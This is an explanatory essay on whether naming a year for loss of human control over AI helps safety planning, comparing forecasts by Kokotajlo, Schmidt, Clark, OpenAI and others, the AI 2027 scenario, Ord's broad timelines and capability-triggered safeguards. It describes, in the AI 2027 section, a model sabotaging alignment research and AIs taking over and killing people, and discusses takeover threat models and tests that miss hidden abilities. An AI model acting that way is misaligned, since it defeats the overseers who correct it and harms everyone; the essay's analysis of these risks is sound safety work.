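# Does naming a year for the end of human control over AI help or harm safety planning?

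## What a forecast with a year in it claims

Some AI researchers, company founders and forecasters name a year by which AI may act beyond human control, or by which developers may take a step towards that. A dated forecast is a prediction that ties an AI event to a named year, with or without a probability. Most of these forecasts stem from a worry about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that matter. Safety planning is the work of getting safeguards ready before that happens, including monitoring, security, legislation and research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). People who do this work disagree about whether naming a year helps or hinders them.

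Whether naming a year helps or harms safety planning is a separate question from whether the year is correct, though the two are easily confused. A company may build a safeguard it later needs because of a date that turns out wrong. Naming the right year may still do harm, for instance by convincing rival companies that they have to hurry.

Three such dates came out in September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee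 on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, put the chance that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50% (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

Those dates are about fifteen months, a little over two years, and three or four years after December 2026, with the last depending on whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030. But they refer to three different events, and only Kokotajlo attached a probability. To plan around a year, people need to know where it falls in the range of possible years and what is supposed to happen in it.

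### The most likely year and the middle year

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 writes down, for each coming year, the chance that a given AI event first happens in that year. The numbers here are invented.

| Year | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
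| 2031 | 9% | 66% |
| 2032 | 7% | 73% |
| 2033 | 5% | 78% |
| 2034 | 4% | 82% |
| 2035 | 3% | 85% |
| 2036–2050 | 10% | 95% |
| Later or never | 5% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by which the chance reaches one half, here 2030. A percentile is the year by which the chance reaches a stated percentage. The 10th percentile here is 2027, and the 90th is around 2043 if the chance for 2036–2050 is spread evenly. These figures all describe the same opinion, so the forecaster can truthfully answer "2028" to one journalist and "2030" to another. Although 2028 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

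The mode comes before the median because the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late years. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, since the event cannot happen earlier than now, but a shortage of chips, a missing idea or a new law could delay it by decades. The probability on those late years pulls the median later, because half of the total must fall on each side of it, but does not affect the mode, which is the single most likely year. If the forecaster moved ten percentage points from 2029 to "later or never", the median would move to 2031 and the mode would stay at 2028.

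This difference has already caused confusion. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up sharply during 2027. That year was the group's mode, while Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. When the group released a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with a figure that the new model produced from median inputs, which made the group's change of view look larger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong, but "tricky", since the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The word "median" can also be ambiguous, because a model run once with every input at its median can give a different year from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs, and the group publishes both.

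The probability that something happens by a given year tells us which percentile of the forecast that year is. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that AI systems will be able to build their own successors by the end of 2028, which makes 2028 about the 60th percentile of his forecast. He put the figure for 2027 at 30%, and expects that if 2028 passes without the event, the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency. Much of the remaining 40% therefore presumably falls well after 2028, which gives his forecast the same lopsided shape as the one in the invented table.

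### Which event the year belongs to

At least six things go by names like "the end of human control", and the mildest is automated coding. An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI would greatly change the company, but people there could still be in charge. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

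Automated AI research goes further, since the AI would also choose the experiments and interpret the results. The process is recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI designs and trains a more capable next one with little or no human work. The definitions differ on human involvement, which matters most for control. Clark means research with no human involved, while OpenAI says its planned automated researcher "can work under human supervision". Someone could therefore agree with OpenAI about March 2028 and think Clark's event is many years off, even though headlines would use much the same phrase for both.

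Most forecasters use "superintelligence" to mean an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Fortune (2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a much more demanding one from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google: "intelligence beyond the sum of all humans". An AI could outperform every individual expert and still fall short of eight billion people working together, so a year forecast under one definition doesn't apply to the other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has an even looser meaning. The AI Futures Project defines it as top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

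All of these are capabilities. The point of no return is instead the moment after which human action can no longer prevent loss of control. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, a post from 2020, described it as the day when people working on AI safety "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", and argued that this could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI. Kokotajlo sketched three ways it might happen. A company might be close to deploying a dangerous system, with alignment unsolved and competitors about to copy it, so stopping that one company would achieve nothing. Narrower AI systems might become so embedded in the economy that political and commercial pressure rules out a change of course. Or AI persuasion tools might split the public into hostile camps that can no longer discuss the risk seriously. In November 2020 Kokotajlo put the chance of passing this point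 by 2030 at about 50%.

Human influence over AI may decline over years, in which case no particular day would mark the end of control. People also might not notice when control ended. A company can check whether its AI has trained a successor, but the claim that nothing could now change the outcome is very hard to test, even in hindsight.

Loss of control may come later than the point of no return, and it may not be visible when it happens. It also differs from human extinction, the subject of Coxon's warning, because people could lose control of AI and still survive, whether they lived well or badly afterward.

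Finally, the year can mark a human decision to hand over control. In December 2025 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian that humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. According to the print version, which appears on Magzter as *Ultimate Risk AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, the choice could start a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment when humans lose control. Such a forecast assumes that people will still be in control when the year arrives, because otherwise they could not make the decision.

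### Schmidt's San Francisco consensus

A single speech can forecast several of these events. In April 2025, Schmidt spoke at a summit on AI and biotechnology held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he chairs (SCSP, *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition*, 2025). According to the transcript, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, he said that within one year AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and match the best graduate students in mathematics. He said general intelligence would arrive within three to five years, and described it as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker or politician. By then, computers would be improving themselves and learning to plan, and "they don't have to listen to us anymore". Superintelligence, smarter than the sum of humans, would arrive within six years "just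 based on scaling", meaning larger models and more computing power. Counting from April 2025, he was forecasting general intelligence by 2028 to 2030 and superintelligence by 2031. He added that this path needs an enormous amount of electricity and is moving faster than democracy and law can respond.

Schmidt presented all this as what other people believe. He called it the San Francisco consensus because, he said, everyone who believes it lives there, and he joked that it may be something in the water. He gave no probability. His line about AI not having to listen to us leaves open that it still might, but Futurism turned it into a warning that AI "won't take orders from us anymore".

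Later versions changed both the event and the number of years. According to the organizers' summary, *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, the consensus at the RAISE Summit in Paris was that the world could transform in about three years, and Schmidt's personal view was about six. In a December 2025 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, the consensus had become three shared premises, none of them about loss of control: that ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, that superintelligence may emerge within two to five years, and that it will bring unprecedented benefits.

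Schmidt restated the forecast at Harvard on 1 December 2025, this time for recursive self-improvement, which he explained as AI "learning on its own". According to the fuller quotation in The Sociable's *I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit*, people in San Francisco say two years and Schmidt doubles that to four, which points to the end of 2029. He had also doubled the consensus figure in Paris, so the four years look more like a rule of thumb than a calculation. At Harvard he then said that at some point somebody will have to say "We just went too far", and that there is no agreement on where that point lies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself*. His Harvard forecast therefore gives a year for the capability but not for when people should step in.

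Schmidt's use of the term "recursive self-improvement" also shifted. In April he said that AI was writing 10 to 20% of the code in the research programs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and called that recursive self-improvement. At Harvard he said of recursive self-improvement, "This is not true today." In March 2026, in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said it was still "not happening yet", but that the consensus was now for a "superintelligence moment" within two to three years. He described a company with a thousand human researchers switching on perhaps a million AI ones, limited only by electricity. Taken at face value, the consensus date for superintelligence had moved from 2031 to 2028 or 2029 in eleven months. It is hard to tell how much of that was a change of opinion and how much was a looser description of the event.

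### Eight statements side by side

The table lists Schmidt's two best-known versions with the other statements. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the calendar year shown is that number added to the date of the speech.

| Speaker | Date made | Event | Year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | Point of no return | By 2030 | About 50% |
| Schmidt, reporting a consensus | April 2025 | Superintelligence that need not listen to people | By 2031 | None |
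| Schmidt | December 2025 | Recursive self-improvement | By the end of 2029 | None |
| Kaplan | December 2025 | Human decision on letting AI train itself | By 2030 | None |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no human involved | By the end of 2028 | About 60% |
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | None (a target) |
| Coxon, reporting colleagues' beliefs | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | By the end of the decade | None ("could") |
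| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | By the end of 2028 | About 50% |

Four of the eight forecasts give a year for some form of automated research or self-improvement. Kaplan gives a year for a decision. Schmidt's April version is about a capability, with an added remark about obedience. Only Kokotajlo's statement, made six years ago in 2020, is about whether people can keep control. Coxon's warning is about one possible result of losing control, rather than the loss itself.

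Three of the eight dates come with a probability. The "could" in Coxon's post is consistent with a 2% chance or a 40% chance, which would justify very different plans. OpenAI's date is a different kind of statement because the company is working to meet it. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal in October 2025, he called it more useful than trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

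So to get a year for loss of control from most of these forecasts, a reader has to add a view about what happens between the capability and the loss, and how long that takes. *AI 2027* did include both dates. As summarized by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, it forecast general intelligence by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Three years is a long time in safety planning, but press coverage tends to leave out this gap. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* above an article about a revised estimate for when AI might write code autonomously. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* pointed out that the revision did not predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. Something similar happened to Coxon, who had spoken of the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied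 in support with a personal estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade". The next day, Leong's (2026) *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* gave a year that neither of them had named.

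## The case for naming a year

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, have made the fullest case for putting dates on AI forecasts, mostly in defense of their own scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, knowing that they could depict only one of many possible futures. Most of the arguments in their case for dates don't depend on choosing a single year.

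### *AI 2027* and its title year

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, and the finished version came out on 3 April 2025. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded it all and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, the companies and the AIs, and on feedback from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

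The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace, and in February China steals the model. OpenBrain soon has a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper, and by the middle of the year AI does all its research. Then staff notice signs that the latest model is sabotaging alignment research, and someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times. With China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

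The story has two endings, one for each way the committee could vote. If it chooses to race, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in 2030, once the AIs have built enough robots and factories to manage without people, they kill almost everyone. If it chooses to slow down, researchers get a few extra months to align the AI, and they succeed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland put the point of no return in the race ending at late 2027, more than two years before the killing starts. He also said the team wrote two endings because they worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were.

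The year in the title of *AI 2027* was partly a forecast and partly left over from the first draft. When drafting began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing, according to the AI Futures Project's record of his forecasts. Lifland's own median at publication was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that they kept the earlier year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that moving to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which presumably means there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

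### What a vague view leaves out

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues wrote the AI 2027 scenario partly to find out what they themselves believed. Kokotajlo said in a Lawfare podcast that many people who write out their expectations in detail find that their view was "actually just incoherent" (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, 2025). He and Lifland have run workshops in which participants spend a couple of hours writing a history of the next couple of decades of AI. Several people listed the advances they expected soon, skipped 15 years to superintelligence, and then shortened their forecasts when they noticed that nothing in their account would take 15 years.

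Plans can have gaps of the same kind. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes one that the team found while writing a later scenario. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but a robust agreement would need technology for checking the other side's compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The team added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. They also tried for a while to write a version of the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* in which alignment took longer than two or three months and things still ended well, but could not come up with one that seemed realistic.

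The drawback of detail is that every specific claim lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. Vague statements are more likely to be true, as Lifland told AXRP. For example, the team had to choose particular goals for their misaligned AI, and he recalls putting the probability of those goals at perhaps 10 or 20%.

Picking the most likely event at every step causes a different problem, because it leaves out extraordinary events even when at least one will probably happen. If the chance of such an event is 3% in any given month, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more of them.

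*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a broadly admiring review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of extinction from AI, argues that this smoothness makes the story run too fast. A hardware breakthrough can speed AI up, but a war or firm regulation can slow it down by much more. People who plan building work step by step underestimate how long it will take because they also leave out interruptions. This bias could explain some of the shortened forecasts in the workshops, since anyone who lists only the expected advances will tend to predict too early a date.

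A story needs dates, because a problem like the missing verification technology only shows up when events have a set order and set gaps between them. But several stories can be written with different dates. Kokotajlo told Frazier that with infinite time the team would have portrayed "a whole spread of different possibilities". Others have since done something similar. The British government's science office, GO-Science, published five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five with two endings each. A range of stories therefore serves this purpose at least as well as one, though it takes more work to write and read.

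### Finding out who was right

Concrete predictions also make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right", as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast up to 2026, and because it gave dates, Alexander could list its misses in Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo had expected American controls on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI win over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. The controls came in late 2022, and AI won at Diplomacy the same year. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda had not come by April 2025. Alexander still thought the forecast was remarkably good for something written before ChatGPT.

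The team invited the same treatment for *AI 2027*. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. In February 2026, two *AI 2027* authors graded their predictions for 2025. Lifland told AXRP that the rival scenarios have been disappointing so far, given how much attention the original received.

A forecast that names only a year is not much use for scoring, though, because it doesn't include a probability. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and another gives it 5%. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.09 and 0.0025. If it does, they score 0.49 and 0.9025. Over many such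 questions, the forecaster with the better probabilities should end up with the lower average.

Scoring works better when forecasts give a range of years with probabilities instead of a single year, and when they make many small predictions instead of one large one. *AI 2027*, for example, made claims about 2025 and 2026 that came due before the year in its title. It describes these claims as much better grounded than the rest because they mostly extended existing trends.

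### Counting back from a deadline

People can use a date to work out when to start. If a safeguard takes two years to build and people may need it by the end of 2028, the work has to begin by the end of 2026. In the plan for a pause between the United States and China, the pause had to come before the superhuman coder, the verification technology before the pause, and the research program before the technology. Without a date, it would have been easy to list all of these as good ideas and miss that the research had to start first.

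Such a calendar is probably useful only so far ahead. AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, with a superhuman coder just built and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) already stolen. The team chose that moment because it was the last one that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that point, major governments would consider extreme moves, and the exercises have ended in very different ways, including a few world wars. Counting back from an earlier event seems reasonable, but a schedule that depends on the order of later events would be mostly guesswork.

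This argument depends on having a deadline, but the deadline doesn't have to be the most likely year. In the invented forecast in the previous section, a team that finishes its safeguard at the end of 2028, the most likely year, has a 30% chance of being too late. If it will accept only a 10% chance, it has to finish by the end of 2027. A team working on something less critical might reasonably take longer. Whoever sets the deadlines therefore needs the whole forecast, while the people doing the work may need only their deadline.

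### Warning of a date that will probably be wrong

*AI 2027* was also a warning. The AI Futures Project holds that AGI and superintelligence "might be built soon, and thus we should be prepared", but also says that it cannot confidently predict a specific year. These positions are compatible because preparing too early wastes money and some credibility, while the harm from preparing too late could be irreversible.

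The median alone doesn't show this early risk. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to about 2030 but that he still gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If a forecaster with that view told a government only "2030", officials could easily conclude they had several years to spare. A 20% chance of something this serious is worth disclosing, even though it probably won't happen.

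That is a good reason to publish the 20%, but a weaker reason to publish the year alone. The title *AI 2027* gives no probability, and Lifland said it helped draw more attention to the timing than the team had expected. Some readers fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. He still thinks that many people moved in the right direction, towards believing that it could happen quickly. A statement such as "a one-in-five chance by the end of 2027, and about even odds by 2030" would give the same warning and be harder to misread.

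### Getting institutions to act

Institutions tend to put off problems with no date attached. A date that several of them accept could also help them coordinate, since a regulator, a company and a funder could each plan to be ready by the same year. Kokotajlo and Lifland come close to making this argument. Lifland told Frazier he hoped readers would grasp the subject's importance "on a gut level" and that governments would invest more in emergency preparedness. Kokotajlo said they were not aiming at any one response.

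They got attention. Lifland put the reception at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and the tabletop exercises have drawn congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But this attention doesn't show that anyone changed their plans, and it is hard to say how much of it was due to the year. Lifland credits the format, because a scenario feels more urgent than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end.

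The argument from coordination is the one that most plausibly requires a single year, because several organizations would struggle to coordinate around a probability distribution. But the year doesn't have to be a forecast. All five GO-Science scenarios run to 2030 so that policymakers can test a policy against each of them. That year only marks where the scenarios end, and the exercise would not fail if nothing dramatic happened then.

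### Working on the early years first

Another argument is that people should plan for an early date even though the date is very uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made this argument in reply to an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who wants people to plan around the whole spread of possible dates. Greenblatt agrees that the spread is wide, giving perhaps a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. But he thinks most people should focus on the early scenarios, because their work would do more good if one of those scenarios came about.

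He gives several reasons. Fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, so each extra person counts for more. The world will have changed less by then, so it is easier to design work that suits it. Early scenarios are also riskier, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the risk is higher. People tend to think more practically about events that are close. He also expects work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

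*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organization Forethought, questioned the leverage argument before Ord and Greenblatt's exchange, because the benefit of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. It compares a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by 2035. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more in the later case, mainly because a fast, early transition is more likely to leave power with very few people. At the top of that range, cutting the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 world would do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 world.

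Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this. Donors probably would not, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a short time. For people trying to improve the future other than by preventing a takeover, scenarios more than ten years away look best. Greenblatt later said that a version of this last point was the objection he was most sympathetic to, though it didn't persuade him.

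Leverage also has to be multiplied by probability, which Forethought deliberately leaves out of its comparison. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk by two points in the 2027 world or one point in the 2035 world, and the future is worth 1.5 times as much in the 2035 world. Work aimed at 2027 is then worth more, by 2 to 1.5, if the two worlds are equally likely, but less, by 2 to 3, if the 2035 world is twice as likely. These figures are only illustrative, and Forethought's own estimates rest on uncertain judgments, such as how much influence China will have. But the example shows that Greenblatt's conclusion depends on his fairly high probabilities for the next few years.

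The argument doesn't depend on any particular year, since "within two and a half years" is already a range. His expectation that such work will generally do little harm if AI comes late is more doubtful. That may be true of alignment research, but an AI company can use the same belief in an early date to justify pushing ahead, arguing that a careful developer should get there first.

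## The case against planning around one year

Greenblatt and Forethought disagree about which years deserve the most work, but neither recommends planning for only one. Toby Ord, the philosopher Greenblatt was answering, wants plans to cover every year in which AI might plausibly transform the world. Others reject planning around a single year for different reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the large AI companies' safety policies, would tie each safeguard to what an AI can do rather than to a date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society gradually, think such predictions give false comfort.

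### Planning for every plausible year

In a 2026 essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines for transformative AI, meaning that their forecasts of its arrival should span decades and they should plan using the whole forecast. People in the field usually debate whether timelines are short or long instead. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because AI that powerful would probably disrupt any plan still under way.

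Ord's argument rests partly on disagreement among experts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that well-informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but Ord points out that between equals, the other person sees more clearly about half the time.

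The forecasters' ranges are wide too. Kokotajlo, who is famous for early dates, considers 2028 the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converts this forecast into probabilities for each American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord's own forecast is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

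Disagreement among experts is a better reason to doubt narrow forecasts than to accept any particular broad one. Amodei and Erdil were predicting different events, so some of the gap between their forecasts comes from different definitions. Anyone who combines several experts' forecasts also has to decide whom to include and how much weight to give each, and those choices can easily move the median by several years.

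Ord warns policymakers that uncertainty doesn't entitle them to pick whichever credible date they like best. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, even though the experts think it may well stay quiet. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are almost upon them, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left.

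He would like governments, universities and civil society to prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date. People planning for 2028 can assume the same American president and mostly the same leading companies. By 2035, a burst bubble may have wiped out some of those companies, export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. People who spent years warning that AI was about to transform the world might also have lost their influence.

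Ord defends slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, from planning it to finding readers. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He once worried that there wasn't time to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but he has since met many people who say it led them to work in that area. Ten years ago, he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for AI's possible arrival.

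These examples all succeeded, but many books and research fields don't. The 80% also depends on Ord's forecast. Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If automation made the same book useless, those odds would cut its expected value by about half. That is still a much smaller loss than people might expect from such a short timeline, and a project with a big enough payoff could still be worth doing.

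A whole community can follow Ord's advice more easily than a single team can, because one team can't aim at 2028 and 2045 at once. But a funder can support one team that plans for an early date and another that plans for a late one. Talking to the public is harder, though giving two dates is hardly more complicated than giving one. When a reader complained that friends don't think in probability distributions, Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

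### Borrowing from defense planners

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND reach a similar position from national security in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They point out that defense planners may disagree about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is, but prepare for one without waiting to agree. Those planners look for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and would require a lot of preparation. The researchers want governments to treat early AGI the same way, by asking how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive.

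They also rate the evidence on timing by how consistent and independent the signals are. They give a high rating to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. Specific predicted years get a low rating because nobody has a track record of predicting an event that has never happened, and small changes in a model's inputs can change the predicted year by a lot.

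They sort policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives, instead of planning around one year. Government expertise in evaluating AI systems is useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it doesn't. They ask decision-makers to be open about these assumptions and to set conditions for revisiting them, such as when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own.

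Sarma and colleagues partly accept that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, but warn that this argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". Badly designed rules can favor big companies over startups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result.

The comparison with defense is imperfect because military planners can reason from past wars, while AGI, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, has no precedent. A government with a limited budget also has to decide how much to spend preparing for AI in 2028 and how much for the next pandemic, and it can't do that sensibly without estimating how likely each is. This approach therefore avoids relying on a single year but still needs a forecast. It also needs time. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest credible forecasts are right,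 events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

### Waiting for an ability instead of a date

A capability trigger is a rule that requires a safeguard when an AI passes a test of ability, whatever the date. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains how one would work, using the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

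A company or regulator first sets a threshold by describing a dangerous ability. In Karnofsky's example, the AI can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

Researchers then have to test for the capability. The ideal experiment would give novices the AI and some basic equipment and see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group, but that would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can instead set safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can also have human experts play the part of the AI in a chat, find out where their advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quicker tests. The most common method in 2024 was simpler and mostly involved asking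 the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't replace an expert adviser. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the questions are easier than the real task, but it can be an early warning.

The rule also specifies the safeguards. In this case, the company must reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights. A "red team" of testers can check the first safeguard by trying to break the model's defenses. If the company can't meet both conditions, it must not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

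Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by December 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), and sixteen companies had said they would. The 2024 versions differed in how much they fixed in advance. OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical, and said it would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. Anthropic defined a series of safety levels, each requiring stricter security than the last, and committed to pausing if it fell behind on those requirements, though it has since changed its policy. Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels but would decide case by case which safeguards each one required.

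Such a rule is attractive mainly because people who disagree about dates can all accept it. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year will assume the safeguards are coming soon, while someone who thinks the ability will never come will expect to pay for little more than testing.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) say they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore aim for an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. Most of these safeguards fit the way companies already train models. The researchers acknowledge that some other lines of research might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but they can't tell whether those would be ready in time.

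So 2030 affects their plans, even though they don't predict that anything will happen then. It is early enough to count against slow research, which Ord thinks people undervalue. Both views can be reasonable, because a company that might have to protect a powerful model in four years needs something it can use by then, while a university or a charity can support work that would take fifteen.

### When the trigger fires too late

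Tests can miss abilities that a model already has. A model that seems harmless may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, and some of those improvements may come after its release. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it has memorized similar problems. Missing an ability is the more dangerous mistake, and companies can guard against it by setting the trigger well below the real threshold, though this will cause some false alarms.

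A harder problem is lead time, the time it takes to build a safeguard. Suppose it takes two years to secure a model's weights well enough, and tests give one year's warning before a model becomes dangerous. A company that starts work on security when the warning comes must either pause development for a year or continue without adequate security. To avoid both, it has to start at least a year before the warning, so it needs to estimate when the warning will come.

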